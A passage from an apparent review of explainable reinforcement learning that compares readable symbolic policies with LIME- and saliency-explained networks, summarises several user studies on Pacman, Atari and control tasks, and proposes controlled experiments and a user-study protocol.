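For a short policy, a local explainer is redundant and can mislead. The velocity rule specifies exactly when the car pushes right, but LIME in a narrow neighbourhood gives velocity a weight of zero. It makes sense to replace an exact explanation with an approximate one only if the exact one is too long or doesn't cover what the reader wants to know.

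A symbolic policy often still needs a local explanation. Delfosse and colleagues argue that interpretability is not the same as explainability. A set of rules is the same in every state, while an explanation should show which inputs mattered in a particular state. Even the path through a small tree can mislead. Suppose a tree first tests whether the position is below −0.5 and then, on both branches, whether the velocity is above zero. The path for any state lists both features, but only velocity can change the action. The problem is worse for larger policies, since hardly anyone could tell from a 90-term equation what drives one step of a walking robot. Stieger (2025) therefore adds feature attribution and levels of certainty to a decision tree that can replace a neural controller for heating and ventilation.

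These are good reasons to explain single actions of a symbolic policy, but not to treat it as a black box. For a decision tree, a program can find the exact nearest state where the policy picks a different action. For an equation, calculus gives the slopes without sampling or choosing a neighbourhood. In Landajuela and colleagues' pendulum formula, with the pendulum upright and at rest, the slopes are −20.47 for the angle and −3.12 for the angular velocity.

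Someone with access to a network's weights can compute its gradients just as exactly, so exact slopes alone don't favour equations. But an equation also lets a reader see how the slope changes in other states, which gradients from one state don't show. The slope for angular velocity, for example, is −3.12/cos θ, so it doubles when the pendulum leans 60 degrees.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

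A controlled comparison needs to vary readability and smoothness separately, since most existing examples change both at once. Four outputs are enough:

| | Output jumps | Output changes gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | The velocity rule | The same rule with a gradual threshold |
| Hard to read | A network's chosen action | The same network's action probability |

If LIME's scores differ between the columns but barely between the rows, they measure smoothness. If the rows still differ, the rule and the network behave differently near the explained states, and the next step is to find out where they differ.

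The experiment could run as follows:

1. Train at least ten networks for each task and distil each into a tree and an equation. Keep the pairs that earn similar returns and agree in at least 95% of the states they visit. Also train a network to imitate each symbolic policy.
2. Choose about 200 states for each pair in which both policies take the same action, and group them by their distance from the nearest change of action.
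3. Explain both policies with the same copies, at three widths, using a line, a small tree and a formula as surrogates. *SymTorch* (2026) provides software for the last of these. Its method, SLIME, fits a local formula and adds real data points to the perturbed copies.
4. Compute the four measures within each pair, and compare every explanation of a symbolic policy with the exact answer from its structure.
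5. Change the highest-ranked features in the game itself, where possible, and check whether each policy reacts as its explanation predicts.

Pong would be a good second task after Mountain Car because the returns are already close. Luo and colleagues' equations scored 20.9 and a network scored 19.8, both working from predicted coordinates. In Space Invaders, the same two approaches scored 1,233 and 718, which is too far apart. Shindo and colleagues note that neural Pong agents tend to rely on the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. The experiment could test whether LIME detects this questionable reliance in both kinds of policy, and moving the paddle would show whether LIME was right.

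## Testing what people understand from each kind of policy

LIME scores can't show whether people understand an explained network better than a policy they can read. Testing this requires a user study, in which people work with the explanations and then answer questions about the agent. Only 55 of the 238 works that Saulières places clearly in the field ran one. Other reviews found similar shares. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues in which 16 of 74 papers included user studies. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) cites Nauta and colleagues, who found user studies in 22% of 312 papers on explainable AI in general.

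### What participants have to do

| Task | Correct answer | How to succeed without understanding the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next action | The action the policy takes | Pick the sensible action |
| Identify the agent's goal | The reward it trained on | Rule out the goals that look unlikely |
| Spot a fault | A fault the researchers know about | Call every agent faulty |
| Choose the better agent | The one with the higher score | Watch the agents play and ignore the explanations |
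| Decide when to rely on the agent | Accept its good actions and override its bad ones | Always accept an agent that is usually right |
| Rate satisfaction or trust | None | Any answer counts |

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes two earlier studies. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues added hint pixels to a game's frames, and saliency maps helped non-experts detect agents that relied on the hints. In a driving task, Huang and colleagues showed people the states where a policy's choice matters most, and those people then trusted the better-trained of two agents more.

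### Why ratings and performance diverge

Towers and colleagues trained four DQN agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as fast as possible. They asked 100 people to identify an agent's goal from an explanation, four times for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated each kind of explanation from 1 to 5.

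| Explanation | Correct goal | Felt they understood | Found it easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip of the agent in a similar state during training | 53.0% | 3.56 | 3.23 |
| Forecast of the next 40 rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 | 2.61 |
| Description of the next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 | 3.06 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 | 2.72 |

People felt they understood the description in words almost as well as the clip, but with the description they did little better than guessing. When they were very confident, they were right 60.3% of the time with the clip and 20.8% with the description. The reward forecast got the lowest ratings but came second for accuracy.

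People can understand a sentence like "the agent moves left" without learning what they need to know, because it is clear but compatible with all four goals. A reward forecast contains more useful information but takes more effort to read. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed user studies across explainable AI. According to the summary in *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users*, the 97 studies suggest that explanations make people believe they understand a system, but their effect on trust and satisfaction is unclear. People may even rate a good explanation badly because it shows that the system is weak.

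Objective scores can also be misleading. People's accuracy with the forecast came largely from the agent that tried to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. On the other three goals, they were correct about 30% of the time. With the description in words, people identified the surviving agent 46.5% of the time, but partly because "survive" was the answer they chose most often for every agent.

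The most successful explanation showed what the agent does without giving reasons. Any test of a local explanation should therefore include a group of participants who only watch the agent.

### Saliency maps and reward bars

In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of local explanations from the effect of choosing which states to show. They recruited 133 people online and trained three Pacman agents. One learned from the normal score, one got rewards only for power pills, and one had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts.

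Each participant watched a summary of five clips per agent. Some saw clips picked at random from the agent's play, while others saw clips an algorithm had selected for variety and for a large gap between the agent's best and second-best Q-values. Half of each group also saw saliency maps as a green overlay. Participants named the objects that mattered most to each agent, losing points for wrong choices, and picked the better player from each pair of agents.

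| | Random clips | Random clips with maps | Selected clips | Selected clips with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Average score for naming objects | 1.5 | 0.73 | 2.5 | 2.55 |
| Picked the better agent | 54% | 65% | 70% | 71% |

Seeing selected clips rather than random ones clearly helped people name the right objects. The effect sizes (rank-biserial correlations) were 0.34 without maps and 0.58 with them. This means that someone who saw selected clips would outscore someone who saw random clips about 67% of the time without maps and 79% with them, counting ties as half. For picking the better agent, the effects were 0.30 without maps and 0.13 with them, and only the effect without maps was statistically significant.

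The maps produced no significant improvement on either task. The result closest to significance was for picking the better agent after watching random clips (effect size 0.21, p = 0.062). Among people who saw random clips, those who also saw maps scored half as high at naming objects. Huber and colleagues tested only for an improvement and got p = 0.965, so a test for harm would have given p of about 0.04. This is one unplanned result among many, but it gives little reason to add maps by default. The study couldn't rule out a moderate benefit, because with groups of 33 it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about 0.6 standard deviations or larger.

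*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (Iyer, Li and colleagues, 2018) had already found that saliency maps and plain screenshots were, on average, equally helpful for predicting a Pacman agent's behaviour, but the results differed greatly between trials. In one trial, 75% of the people with screenshots predicted that Pacman would go left, and nearly all of them mentioned a cherry there, while 60% of those with maps predicted that it would go down.

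Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars, which show a reward decomposition as a bar chart, in an experiment first published as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). The 124 participants had no training in AI, and each saw maps, bars, both or neither. They watched an agent choose which of four areas to attack in a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and any explanation. At the end, they described how the agent worked.

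People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). Based on the published variances, the gap was about 23 points, or 0.74 standard deviations, on a scale that gave 25 points for each of four basic ideas about the agent. The effect of reward bars was about 0.46 standard deviations when everyone who saw them was compared with everyone who didn't. For saliency maps, the effect was about 0.31 and not significant (p = 0.086).

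Better descriptions didn't reliably lead to better predictions. At three of the 14 decisions, the people with both explanations predicted worst and those with neither predicted best. Some people tried to consider everything they had seen, when the simple guess was right. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations were correct, so explanations had little room to help. No group did better than guessing when the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones.

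People who saw reward bars also reported more mental demand than those who saw only maps, by 0.54 standard deviations. But the bars let them notice a fault that the agent's actions didn't show. The agent's Q-values predicted heavy penalties for hitting its own side, even when it attacked enemies, because it had sometimes attacked friends at random during training. Only eight people noticed this, all of whom had seen reward bars. A symbolic policy that maps states straight to actions contains no such predictions, so reading it couldn't reveal this kind of error.

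### Asking why, why not and when

Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, took LIME as the inspiration for PolicyExplainer, an interface that answers questions about a policy. But its surrogate is a single decision tree for all the states, not a new linear model around each one. The tree agrees with the policy in at least 99% of states and answers three kinds of question:

- *Why this action?* The interface shows the conditions on the path that the state follows through the tree.
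- *Why not that action?* It finds the nearest state where the policy takes the other action and shows both sets of conditions.
- *When does the agent do this?* It shows the three branches that lead to the action in the most states.

Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with text explanations. They rated PolicyExplainer much higher for ease of understanding, trust and mental effort. Mishra and colleagues report test statistics of U = 0, 2 and 0 for the three ratings, which correspond to rank-biserial effect sizes of 1.00, 0.96 and 1.00. An effect size of 1.00 means that every rating for PolicyExplainer was above every rating for the text.

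Those effects are very large, but they concern participants' opinions. Participants told the experimenter when they thought they had understood an explanation, and nobody checked whether they had. The text also listed every condition for an action, while PolicyExplainer showed one path or the three most common ones, so its advantage may come from brevity as much as from the graphics.

In one example, a robot can carry two boxes but only ever carries one. PolicyExplainer shows that the robot picks up a box only when its hands are empty. All ten participants said that the explanations helped them understand the robot's reasoning. However, this rule doesn't explain why the robot learned to carry only one box at a time.

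Mishra and colleagues also worked with three HIV researchers on a policy for choosing drugs. The researchers found the interface easy to use, and two of them said the questions helped them think through alternatives. This is useful feedback on the design, but it doesn't show that the researchers could tell a good recommendation from a bad one.

### Trees, rule lists and networks

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) compared symbolic and neural policies directly in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*. They used gradient descent to train decision trees in which each question weighs all the features and has a graded answer between no and yes. After training, they kept only the most heavily weighted feature in each question and made its threshold sharp. They did the same for rule lists.

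In their user study, people found the trees and rule lists more helpful than a neural network for making decisions, and also used them more efficiently by an objective measure (p < 0.001 for both). These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-values don't show how large they are. The result supports the view that people can use a small tree more easily than a network's weights. Few teams would give anyone a network's weights, though, so a comparison with a network that comes with explanations would be more practical.

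The belief that trees are easier to understand than equations rests largely on studies of classifiers. Slack and colleagues found that people did better with trees than with weighted sums. This is good evidence about weighted sums, but it doesn't extend to every equation. For example, "force = velocity" is easy to follow without a tree.

Luss and colleagues' Pacman study is closer to the practical comparison. In it, people identified an agent's aim more often from local explanations than from a distilled tree. The tree might well have been more useful for a different task, working out a single action.

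### Size, feature names and expertise

Either kind of explanation can become harder to use as it gets larger. Slack and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the path through a tree got longer. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, people with both kinds of explanation ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. A fair study would therefore limit, or at least measure, the time people spend reading each policy.

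Meaningful feature names help people follow a policy, but they also help people guess its actions without looking at the rule. For example, someone who reads "velocity" may predict a sensible push. Renaming the feature "feature 2" removes this help, so testing both versions would show how much of a policy's apparent clarity comes from its feature names.

The reader's expertise may matter most for explanations that need interpretation. In Huber and colleagues' pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not learned what was important. In the main study, 17 of the people who compared agents had taken an AI course or done AI research. Among them, those shown saliency maps picked the better agent more often than those who weren't. Each group had only four or five of these people, so the result only justifies a larger test.

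Towers and colleagues found that age, education, experience with AI or the game, and other characteristics together explained 22% of the variation in accuracy. They conclude that no characteristic predicted performance. 22% would be a fair amount, but some of it could be due to chance, because the regression had several predictors and 100 people.

### A protocol for comparing a readable policy with an explained network

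The study needs two policies that take the same action in every state participants will see, so that the correct answers are the same for everyone. It should assign people at random to four groups:

| Group | Material |
|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Clips of the agent in ten states |
| Readable policy | The same clips and the symbolic policy |
| Explained network | The same clips, each with a LIME explanation of the network and the nearest counterfactual state |
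| Explained readable policy | The same clips, the symbolic policy and the same kinds of local explanation |

The fourth group separates the effect of the policy's form from the effect of the local explanations. The study could then run as follows:

1. *Fix the main measure in advance.* Correct prediction of the next action is a sensible choice. About 64 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, while 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175.
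2. *Pilot the instructions.* Some of Towers and colleagues' participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Include questions that check comprehension at the start and attention throughout.
3. *Test prediction in 20 new states.* Choose ten where people in the pilot usually guessed right and ten where they usually guessed wrong, with each action equally common. Don't explain the test states, because an explanation of a push to the right gives away the answer.
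4. *Test with and without the material.* Take it away for half of the states in each set. For the other half, let people consult the symbolic policy or request local explanations of other states, and record the time they take.
5. *Plant faults.* The Mountain Car policy could push right at every positive velocity except between 0.02 and 0.03, and a network could learn to imitate it. A rule list shows this exception openly, so include a fault that is hard to find by reading as well, such as the endless loops of the pendulum formulas. Mix in sound policies and count false alarms.
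6. *Test reliance.* Show the action the agent proposes, let people accept or override it, and pay them according to the result. Report good actions they rejected separately from bad ones they accepted.
7. *Ask for ratings last.* Compare them with performance, and don't use them as a substitute for it.
8. *Vary the size, names and readers.* Repeat the study with a larger symbolic policy and with anonymous feature names. Recruit enough control engineers to analyse them as a separate group.

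The analysis should report results for each state as well as the average, since Anderson and colleagues found that explanations helped at some decisions and hurt at others. If the readable-policy group does better only while they can see the policy, they can calculate its actions but haven't learned how the agent behaves. If both groups with local explanations do equally well and beat the group with the readable policy alone, the improvement comes from the explanations rather than the symbolic form. If no group does better than the people who only watched the clips, the team could show more clips instead of explanations.
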